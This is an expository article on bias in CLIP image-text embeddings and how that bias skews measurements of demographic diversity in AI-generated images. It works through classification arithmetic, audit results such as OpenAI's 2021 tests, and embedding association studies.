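# Bias in CLIP image embeddings and its effect on measuring diversity in generated images

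## How CLIP embeddings are made and used to measure diversity

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. A program can then compare a photograph with a sentence, or with another photograph, using simple arithmetic. OpenAI released the first version in 2021, and other groups have since trained many models of the same type.

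Researchers often use CLIP to measure the diversity of pictures made by image generators, the models that make a picture from a written prompt. For example, they use it to estimate how many of a hundred generated pictures of "a doctor" appear to show women, or how much the pictures differ from one another. But CLIP learned from text and images on the web and has its own biases, so if a set of pictures looks unbalanced when measured with CLIP, some of the imbalance may come from CLIP as well as from the pictures. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how CLIP computes its vectors and how researchers use them.

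### Training on image-caption pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original CLIP model on 400 million images from the internet, with the accompanying text as the only supervision (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with the words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

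The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, both neural networks. Each puts out a vector of the same size, which the program scales to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Training then repeats four steps on one batch of *N* pairs after another (Radford and colleagues used *N* = 32,768):

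1. The encoders compute *N* image embeddings and *N* text embeddings.
2. The program takes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of these *N* × *N* numbers, *N* belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatched ones.
3. It multiplies the similarities by a scale factor and converts them into probabilities: for each image, how likely each of the *N* captions is to be its own, and for each caption, how likely each image is.
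4. It adjusts both encoders so that the right answers become more probable. This pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, taken in both directions. With *u* for image embeddings, *v* for text embeddings and *s* for the scale factor:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

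The left-hand fraction is the probability that image *i* belongs with its own caption, and the right-hand fraction is the probability that caption *i* belongs with its own image. Training also sets *s*, which is capped at 100 because higher values made training unstable.

This loss rewards the encoders for using any feature of an image that helps pick out its caption from 32,768. It has no term for gender, race or country, but if web captions name the race of some people and not others, or mention ties mostly alongside men, those patterns help match images to captions and can end up in the vectors.

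"CLIP" also refers to a family of models. Radford and colleagues trained eight sizes, including ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and later CLIP models were trained on other data. A result measured with one model may not hold for another.

### Zero-shot classification

To label an image with CLIP, a researcher writes a short description of each possible class and chooses the class whose description embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the classes.

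CLIP similarities between an image and a text are small. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports values generally between roughly 0 and 0.4. One reason is that images and texts form separate clusters in the shared space, a separation called the modality gap.

A picture of an office worker might have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "a photo of a man" and 0.24 with "a photo of a woman". CLIP multiplies both by 100, as shown in the formula in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), to get scores of 26 and 24. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. "Man" gets *e*²⁶ / (*e*²⁶ + *e*²⁴), or 0.88, and "woman" gets 0.12, so CLIP labels the picture "man".

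If the similarity with the second text were 0.27 instead of 0.24, the label would change to "woman", with a probability of 0.73. A small systematic skew can therefore change the label of every picture near the border, but it would not change the label of a picture with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20.

The 0.88 only compares the two texts the researcher supplied. CLIP also labels a picture of an empty office "man" or "woman", unless the researcher adds a description that fits it better. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test CLIP models. It gives them the texts "man" and "woman" for 8,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and takes the average difference between the two probabilities. The principle is that a model should give both texts the same probability when an image holds no evidence of gender.

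The wording of the descriptions also affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete), and Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points by writing "A photo of a" in front of it. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such phrasings added another 3.5 points. The list of descriptions is in effect part of the classifier, so two studies that use the same CLIP model with different lists are using different classifiers.

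A classifier of this kind can also favour one label across all images. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted the image and text embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 towards each other to close the modality gap. When they shifted the embeddings too far, a few labels received a disproportionate share of the predictions, and the position of each label's text in the embedding space partly predicted which ones. Their ten datasets covered subjects such as food, aircraft and textures and had no demographic labels, so the result is evidence for the mechanism but not for any particular skew about people. The mechanism is a problem for measuring diversity by counting labels, because the counts can change while the images stay the same.

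### Association bias and unequal accuracy

CLIP can be biased in two ways. Association bias is a systematic tendency to place images of one group of people closer to a word or trait than images of another. Unequal accuracy means CLIP recognises some groups, objects or places correctly more often than others.

To measure association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compare the mean probability that the model gives a label on images of a group with the mean on images outside that group. They define the bias as the largest difference over all groups and labels, but in their experiments they averaged the differences over a list of occupations. Unlike measuring accuracy, this calculation doesn't require correct occupation labels, which can't be determined from a face.

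A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still have association bias. For example, it could label gender correctly in every photograph yet give "manager" an average probability of 0.30 on pictures of men and 0.20 on pictures of women. Conversely, a model could recognise 95% of men and 80% of women yet give each occupation the same average probability for both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested gender recognition separately because a model that could not recognise gender would show no association bias, but it also could not distinguish "father" from "mother" in a caption.

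These associations can cause errors. The same researchers note that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. If a generator draws a woman in a tie, the tie may move her picture close enough to "a photo of a man" for her to be classified as a man. Studies of generators mostly use pictures of people at work, which contain many such objects.

### Three ways to measure a set of images

The most common method is to label each image and count the labels. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by classifying the people in the images, eight of them with CLIP's zero-shot labels. More recently, *GLEaN* (2026), a method for explaining generator bias to the public, uses OpenAI's CLIP and eight written prompts to assign a gender to each image from Stable Diffusion XL, and shows the resulting shares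 to participants in a user study. CLIP's errors can skew these shares, because if it mislabels one group more often than another, the mislabeled images are counted in the wrong group.

Other studies score each image against a text, usually its prompt. The standard tool is CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity that Hessel and colleagues designed for judging captions of photographs. It became popular because it needs no human-written captions for comparison, yet agreed better with human ratings than measures that need them. Researchers now also compare average scores between groups of generated people. Association bias distorts these scores. If pictures of men lie closer to "a photo of an engineer", a generator that draws more men will score higher on that prompt even if it depicts engineers no better.

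Researchers can also measure diversity without labels or texts, by how far the image embeddings spread. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators depict abstract concepts, takes the mean cosine distance over all pairs of images in a group. The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct images. If the embeddings separate the faces of one group finely and pack those of another close together, equally varied sets will get different scores. Backgrounds and styles also affect the scores, even when the researcher isn't interested in them. In their 2023 audit of three generators, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues chose another model's embeddings over CLIP's because they wanted vectors that focused on the person in the picture.

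### From errors to a wrong count

The effect of a labelling error on a measured share can be calculated. A confusion matrix shows, for each true class, how often the classifier assigns each label. Recall is the share of images in a class that the classifier labels correctly. The table gives an invented example with 100 images of women and 100 of men.

| True class | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Recall |
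|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Man | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 85 | 115 | |

The measured share of women is 85 out of 200, or 0.425. The parity gap, the distance from equal shares, is therefore 0.075, although the set is exactly balanced. (For two groups the gap is the absolute difference from 0.5. For more groups it is the mean absolute difference from the equal share.)

This classifier can also make women look more common than they are. In a set with 10% women, it would correctly label 80% of the women and mislabel 5% of the men as women, for a measured share of 12.5%. The measured gap would be 0.375 instead of the true 0.40, so the set would look more balanced than it is. At 20% women, the two kinds of error cancel and the measured share is correct.

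A classifier with equal recall for both groups can also miscount them. With recall of 0.90 for each, it would measure a set with 10% women as having 18%. The direction of the error depends on both the classifier and the set, and a researcher who knows the confusion matrix can use it to correct the count.

That matrix has to come from comparable images and labels. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on 2,500 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by perceived race, gender and age. Average recall across five racial categories was 0.767, but recall for White faces was only 0.516, and CLIP labelled 212 of the 500 White faces as Latino. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that a CLIP classifier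 was 95.3% accurate on race and 99.9% on gender for 1,832 generated faces, with the race and gender specified in the prompt used as the correct labels. Faces generated from a prompt such as "a Black woman" are probably easier to classify than photographs of real people, and this test assumes that the generator followed the prompt.

The choice of classifier can substantially affect the result. Onoda and colleagues generated 3,200 images from 200 occupation prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured their racial balance with three classifiers. The parity gap, converted from their own score, was 0.185 with CLIP, 0.228 with a vision-language model and 0.162 with the FairFace classifier. The maximum possible gap with five categories is 0.32. FairFace skipped images in which the detector found no face. The images had no reference labels, so it is unknown which figure is closest to the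 true balance.

### Perceived attributes

The "true class" is also hard to define for people in generated images. A person in a photograph can say what their gender or ethnicity is, but *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, points out that generated figures have neither, only features that viewers read as social markers. A classifier can therefore be right or wrong only about their perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race or age that a viewer would see.

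People often disagree about the race or ethnicity of a person in an image. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label 648 web images by perceived race or ethnicity. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.654, only slightly higher than the 0.638 between people and an automatic classifier. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories. Some of CLIP's confusion of White with Latino faces may therefore come from the categories themselves, which makes recall figures for either group uncertain. The label sets also leave people out. Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed considered more than two genders.

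Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid fixed labels. They generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, grouped the portraits' embeddings into 24 clusters, and checked which clusters a generator's pictures of professions fell into. This method doesn't label any single figure as a woman or a man, but it still relies on an embedding model to measure how alike the pictures are.

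### What counts as diverse

Even with perfect labels, a researcher has to choose what to compare each group's share with. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish equal shares for all groups from shares that match an outside population, such as a country's workforce. If 20% of the people in an occupation are women, a set of images with 20% women matches the workforce but has a parity gap of 0.30. Smith and colleagues also criticize most studies for measuring the distance from a target without defining an acceptable distance.

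For some prompts, neither target fits. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) distinguishes prompts such as "farmer", for which a generator should vary the people it draws, from prompts such as "actress" or "Maasai person", for which it should not vary the gender or ethnicity that the prompt specifies.

Visual variety is distinct from demographic balance and can fall as balance improves. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a method that rewrites prompts to make a generator's output more balanced, raised the effective number of perceived racial groups in Stable Diffusion's pictures by 1.56, as labelled by FairFace, but the spread of the pictures' CLIP embeddings around their centre fell by 0.398. For gender, both measures rose. The rewritten prompts also produced 395 fewer detectable faces, so the sets before and after rewriting are not strictly comparable.

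## OpenAI's 2021 audit of CLIP on photographs of people

In the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested the model for bias on photographs of real people, using portraits from FairFace and pictures of members of the US Congress. Later that year, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) revisited the main tests in *Evaluating CLIP* and named ViT-L/14 as the version used for the labelling results. The figures are five years old, but researchers still use this size of CLIP, as Onoda and colleagues did in 2026.

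### Accuracy on FairFace

FairFace's labels cover two genders, seven racial categories and nine age ranges. Radford and colleagues first used CLIP to classify the portraits zero-shot. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on FairFace's labels using features from CLIP's image encoder. This second method doesn't use the text encoder. For comparison, they tested FairFace's own classifier and a logistic regression on the features of a model trained on Instagram pictures.

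The table gives the percentage of correct labels for White people and for the six other racial categories together.

| Classifier | Race: White | Race: others | Gender: White | Gender: others | Age: White | Age: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 58.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| CLIP features, trained classifier | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| FairFace's classifier | 93.7 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
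| Instagram features, trained classifier | 90.8 | 87.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |

CLIP's zero-shot gender classification was accurate in all the race and gender groups that Radford and colleagues compared, ranging from 95.3% for White women to 98.3% for Indian women and Middle Eastern men. Average accuracy was almost equal for men (96.9%) and women (97.0%), so in a set of such portraits with equal numbers of men and women, the errors would barely change the measured gender ratio.

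When classifying race, the zero-shot classifier correctly labeled only 58.3% of White faces. If CLIP had to choose only between White and non-White, as it did when later researchers repeated the test, it labeled 41.7% of White faces as non-White and 8.7% of non-White faces as White. At those rates, CLIP would label 33.5% of portraits as White in a set where half the people are White. This fits the low recall for White faces that Onoda and colleagues found.

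The classifier trained on features from CLIP's image encoder correctly labelled 93.4% of White faces and 92.8% of the others, so it would measure the same balanced set as 50.3% White. The image features therefore contained most of the information needed to reproduce the FairFace annotators' labels, and this error came from using written labels to separate White faces from the others. A researcher with labelled photographs similar to the images under study could remove much of the error by training a classifier on CLIP's features, without retraining CLIP itself.

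### Why good accuracy did not settle the question

Accuracy on gender, race and age does not measure association bias, such as a tendency to link some faces with crime more than others. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) set different fairness criteria for CLIP depending on whether people would agree on the right label. If people would agree, the model should reproduce the label equally well for every group, and if they would not, each group should be equally represented among the images that get the label.

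Radford and colleagues also argued that high accuracy on a minority group does not mean the group will be treated well, because a company could cite that accuracy to justify a facial recognition system and then deploy it in ways that hurt its members.

There is now broader evidence that a model's overall accuracy is a weak guide to its biases. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models and compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. On a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the worst group is usually blond men, the two were fairly well correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean the same ordering of models, 0 no relation). On pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object could mislead the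 model, the correlation was only 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst group of cars. The car results support the general point but aren't evidence of any particular demographic skew.

### Crime-related and non-human labels

In the best-known test in the audit, Radford and colleagues used CLIP to classify 10,000 FairFace photographs to see whether degrading labels fell more often on some groups than on others. They used 21 labels. Fourteen combined FairFace's seven racial categories with its two genders, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

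CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs. The rates by race, in percent, were:

| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces almost twice as often as to faces from the group with the next-highest rate. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since the confidence interval for Black faces ran from 12.6% to 16.4%. CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces, and Black faces ranked fourth.

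Radford and colleagues do not explain this order. One possible reason is that CLIP's racial labels matched White faces poorly, as the accuracy test had shown. If "white man" is a poor match for a photograph of a White man, "suspicious person" needs a lower similarity score to be chosen instead. This can't fully explain the order, though, because the same weakness should also have given White faces the highest rate of non-human labels.

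CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. This difference is an association bias, and it occurred even though CLIP's accuracy at classifying gender varied very little across groups.

Age made a large difference too. Among people aged 20 or younger, about 18% received a crime-related label and 14% a non-human one. The crime-related share was about 12% for people between 20 and 60, and zero for people over 70.

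### What the label "child" changed

CLIP gave harmful labels most often to photographs of young people, so Radford and colleagues repeated the test with one more label, "child". The table shows the percentage of photographs given either kind of harmful label before and after "child" was added, from age three upwards.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
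| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding a label doesn't change the image embeddings or their similarity to the old labels. Since CLIP picks the label with the highest similarity, each photograph either keeps its old label or moves to "child". Suppose a picture of a six-year-old boy has a similarity of 0.21 with the best of the fourteen race and gender labels, 0.22 with "animal" and 0.25 with "child". CLIP would label it "animal" using the original list, but "child" using the longer one. The fall from 35.0% to 4.3% consists entirely of photographs that moved to "child" in this way. They were probably mislabelled at first because the fourteen labels described men and women, so none suited a small child.

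The longer list did not remove the association. The boy's picture is still closer to "animal" than to the label for his race and gender, so the error will return with any list that includes "animal" but no closer label. Adding "child" hardly changed the rates for adults. The 35% rate depended on the list of labels and the set of photographs as well as on CLIP. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of labels "class design" and warn that it matters especially for CLIP, because anyone can write a new class.

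A researcher who counts people in images should therefore report the list of labels along with the CLIP version. A list with only "man" and "woman" forces every boy and girl into an adult category. If the list also includes "child", some photographs that had the right race and gender label may move to "child" and drop out of the count. Radford and colleagues do not report how many did. Removing labels can also make a classifier look more accurate. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports high accuracy on race for CLIP on generated faces, but it used only four racial labels. It left out "Latino" and "Middle Eastern", which earlier studies had found easy to confuse with other categories.

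### Photographs of members of Congress

Radford and colleagues modelled their last bias test on a 2020 study of commercial image-recognition services by Schwemmer and colleagues. The test used photographs of members of Congress, who all have the same job. If CLIP assigns different occupations to the men and the women, the difference can't come from their work, though it may come from their clothes or the setting.

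CLIP first labelled each member of Congress as a man or a woman, and it made no mistakes. Radford and colleagues suspect it helped that the photographs were clear and centred on the person, unlike many in FairFace.

Agarwal and colleagues next kept every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, instead of only the most probable one. They acknowledge that CLIP was not built to be used this way, but argue that the lower-ranked labels can still reveal bias. The first list contained 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

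The 0.5% and 4% thresholds are close together in cosine similarity. With CLIP's scale factor of 100, two labels at those percentages for the same picture differ by ln(8)/100, or about 0.02. An even split among 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so a label needs only slightly more than an even share to pass the lower threshold.

The second list combined all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photographs. From this list, CLIP attached labels for hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", more often to women than to men. It attached high-status occupations, such as "executive" and "doctor", more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge".

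Lowering the threshold on this list from 4% changed the labels typical of men to "suit", "tie" and "necktie". "Executive" and "military person", which had appeared only for men, now appeared for women too. The labels for women's appearance stayed uncommon among men. Some of these labels may be accurate, since most congressmen wear ties. Accuracy doesn't explain as well why "brown hair" was uncommon among men, since plenty of men have it.

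How much this matters for measuring diversity depends on the method. A researcher who counted men and women by the best-matching label would have had a perfect result on these photographs, and the label "nanny" would never have appeared. Comparing average CLIPScores between groups uses the similarities directly, and a systematic difference of 0.02 is large enough to see there.

### The limits of the audit

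Radford and colleagues call their tests preliminary and by no means comprehensive. They note that FairFace has a smaller proportion of White faces than earlier datasets but still leaves out entire large demographic groups. They say they used its two genders and seven races only so that others could compare the results with earlier work. In their view, accuracy on such a benchmark often fails to measure fairness in real use. They also expected the results of the label test to change with the choice of classes and the wording of each class, but the only such change they reported was adding the class "child".

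Ali and colleagues criticize the audit for covering only a few tasks and datasets. They also point out that FairFace's labels record only perceived attributes, because third parties assigned them.

The audit is also a limited guide to measuring generated images, because FairFace pictures are cropped portraits with almost no surroundings. It could not show how CLIP's associations with ties, tools and other objects affect the labels it gives to people.

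### Later tests on newer models

Researchers who repeated the harmful-label test on other CLIP-type models found almost no non-human labels but many crime-related ones. The groups that received the most crime-related labels varied by model.

The closest check, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), also used OpenAI's own model, testing CLIP ViT-L/14 on a balanced set of about 10,000 FairFace portraits. The model assigned crime-related labels to 13% of the portraits, close to the 2021 level, and non-human labels to 0%, down from 4.9%. The model's training data had not changed, so the drop in non-human labels probably comes from the study's procedure, which pooled the scores within each set of harmful labels before comparing them.

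Al Sahili and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a family of open-source models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. These models assigned crime-related labels less often, to 3% to 6% of the portraits, but some assigned them much less evenly between genders. In the ViT-L/14 version trained on two billion image-caption pairs, one gender received these labels 3.65 times as often as the other, compared with 1.23 times in OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

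*DataComp* (2023), a project on how to select training data for CLIP-type models, includes the same kind of test for two newly trained models. The first learned from filtered web images with blurred faces, the second from web images plus four outside collections in which the faces were visible. Neither gave a non-human label to more than 0.1% of any racial group in FairFace. The crime-related labels told a messier story:

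- In the first model, White faces received them most often (24.3%) and Black faces least often (4.4%).
- In the second, Southeast Asian (35.3%) and East Asian faces (30.9%) came first and White faces last (16.8%). OpenAI's model had given these labels to only 1.3% of East Asian faces.
- On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the second model gave them to just 13.2% of Asian faces.

*DataComp* put the crime-related and non-human labels on separate lists, so part of the difference from the 2021 results may come from how the labels were grouped.

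OpenAI's good result on gender did not carry over to other versions of CLIP either. The first of these models correctly classified the gender of 95.4% of Black women in FairFace but 79.3% of Black men. In a set of Black faces with equal numbers of men and women, it would label 58% as women, while OpenAI's 2021 model would label 50.4% as women. The choice of CLIP version alone can therefore introduce an error large enough to distort a study of generated images.

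In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on 597 pictures from the Chicago Face Dataset instead of OpenAI's photographs. The people pictured all wore the same grey T-shirt and chose their own race and gender labels. The study kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels but replaced its fourteen race and gender labels with one, "human being". Scores for the non-human labels were close to zero, but the ViT-L/14 models labelled 77% of Black, 71% of Latino, 61% of White and 28% of Asian faces "criminal".

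These rates are far higher than any in the 2021 audit, and Black faces now had the highest rate. The models and photographs also differed, but the list of labels probably accounts for much of the increase, because few captions would describe a portrait with a phrase as vague as "human being". Birhane and colleagues concede that a synonym for that phrase, a different sentence around the labels or another model could reverse their results. They still consider the outcome damning, because they followed the standard example code and used photographs that should have been easy to classify.

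## Tests of what CLIP associates with race, nationality and gender

Embedding association tests compare CLIP's similarities directly, so they can detect associations too weak to change which label scores highest. In 2022 Robert Wolfe, Aylin Caliskan and a colleague published three studies of such associations in CLIP, all on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a smaller model than the ViT-L/14 used in the 2021 audit.

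### How an embedding association test works

The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how easily people pair faces with words. The version for CLIP needs two groups of images, *X* and *Y*, and two lists of words, *A* and *B*. For each image *x*, a program subtracts the mean cosine similarity with the words in *B* from the mean with the words in *A*:

$$s(x,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(x,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

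The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all images:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here is an invented example with three images per group and two word lists, one of words like "we" and "our" and the other of words like "they" and "their".

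| Image | Mean similarity, "we" words | Mean similarity, "they" words | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.221 | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| X2 | 0.218 | 0.211 | 0.007 |
| X3 | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| Y1 | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.005 |
| Y2 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.002 |
| Y3 | 0.209 | 0.210 | −0.001 |

The average score is 0.007 in group X and 0.002 in group Y. Dividing the difference (0.005) by the standard deviation of the six scores (0.0038) gives an effect size of 1.3.

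A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The program splits the six images into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and recalculates the difference each time. Two of the 20 splits, including the real one, give a difference of at least 0.005, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With only six images, even a large effect could easily be due to chance.

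A large effect size can come from a small difference in similarity. With CLIP's scale factor of 100, a shift of 0.005 in similarity only changes an even split between two labels to 62% and 38%.

A single-category version uses one text instead of two word lists. It subtracts the text's average similarity to one group of images from its average similarity to the other, and again divides by the standard deviation.

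### White faces and American identity

*American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) adapted two experiments by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, who had found that Americans implicitly link being American with being White. Wolfe and Caliskan used 597 Chicago Face portraits, all of people who lived in the United States. Birhane and colleagues later used the same portraits. The first test compared eight "we" words (such as "our", "us" and "familiar") with eight "they" words (such as "their", "them" and "other"). Two single-category tests used the descriptions "a photo of someone who is patriotic" and "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America".

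The table gives the effect sizes for CLIP. A positive number means White faces were closer to the "we" words or to the description.

| Text | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words rather than "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |

All of these except −0.01 were statistically significant. Wolfe and Caliskan used Welch's t-test instead of a permutation test because the groups differed in size.

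An effect of 0.46 is modest. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a random White face scores higher than a random Asian face 63% of the time. The effect for the immigrant description is strong. Under the same assumption, the Asian face would be closer to that description in 80% of pairs.

The study's title is broader than its results for CLIP. CLIP placed Black faces as close to the "we" words as White faces, and only slightly closer than White faces to the immigrant description. Wolfe and Caliskan also tested two similar models, SLIP and BLIP. The evidence for a link between White and American is most consistent in the comparison with Asian faces, since White faces were closer to the "we" words in all three models. In SLIP, however, Latino faces were closer to those words than White faces, with an effect of 0.49.

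### Morphed faces

In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) examined how CLIP labels faces that mix features of two groups. Hypodescent is the social rule, also known as the one-drop rule, that assigns people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. An image generator turned portraits of Asian, Black or Latino people into portraits of White people of the same gender in steps of 5%, producing 1,000 series of 21 images for each pair of groups. At each step, CLIP chose between two labels, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person".

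The table shows how often CLIP chose the Asian, Black or Latino label, in percent, when that group's portrait made up 75%, 50% or 25% of the mixture.

| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
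| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

The pattern is clear for women, but for men it is weak in the Black–White series and absent in the other two. Psychologists have found stronger hypodescent for men than for women, so CLIP did not simply reproduce the human pattern.

As the faces changed, their similarity to the White label varied little, with a standard deviation between 0.007 and 0.010, compared with 0.013 to 0.028 for the other groups' labels. Similarity to the White label rose and fell mostly with similarity to "a photo of a person", with correlations between 0.60 and 0.82. The choice of label therefore seems to have depended mainly on whether the similarity to "Asian", "Black" or "Latina" exceeded a nearly fixed level. This may also help explain why the 2021 audit found so many White faces with other labels.

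It also means the result depends on the wording, since a phrase that raised or lowered this fixed level would move the point at which the label changes. When Wolfe and colleagues added the label "mixed race", CLIP on average placed the intermediate Black–White male faces closest to it. However, similarity to that label peaked near the Black end of the series, whereas it should peak at the midpoint if CLIP were detecting a mixture.

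The 50% images also may not look halfway between the two groups. The generator made them by averaging its internal vectors for the two portraits, and Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that such generators can have racial biases too. People's ratings of the same faces would give a better midpoint.

The study also measured whether each face was closer to 25 unpleasant words, such as "poison" and "jail", or to 25 pleasant ones. In the Black–White series, faces closer to the Black label tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The correlations with the Asian label in the Asian–White series were negative (−0.43 and −0.22), and those for the Latino–White series were close to zero. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in pleasantness between images, so most of it had other causes. The word lists seem to work, since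 CLIP's scores for 900 everyday pictures had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings of pleasantness.

### When CLIP leaves race unnamed

Linguists call a word form marked when it adds something to the ordinary form, as "lioness" adds "-ess" to "lion". In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP similarly treats some people as the ordinary case. For 86,744 FairFace photographs, they compared the label "a photo of a person" with labels that also named a race.

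The plain label came first for 47.9% of White people, just under 17% of Middle Eastern people, and 5.0% or less of each of the other five groups. In a separate comparison with gender labels, the plain label came first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. With age labels, it came first for more than half of people in their thirties and forties but for only 6.7% of people over 70.

This affects anyone who adds a neutral option to a list of labels. Suppose a set contains 50 White and 50 Black people, and a researcher discards every picture labelled "a person". Even if all the remaining labels are correct, about 26 White and 48 Black people are left, so the measured share of White people is 35% instead of 50%.

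Wolfe and Caliskan also calculated the average cosine similarity between all pairs of photographs within each group. It was lowest for White people (0.573) and highest for Indian people (0.626), and lower for men (0.566) than for women (0.592). If researchers measured diversity by average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, the photographs of White people would score 14% higher than those of Indian people.

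Wolfe and Caliskan attribute this to CLIP giving more weight to race when a person isn't White. But FairFace pictures come from the web, and those of White people may vary more in lighting, expression or quality. That could also explain the result, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

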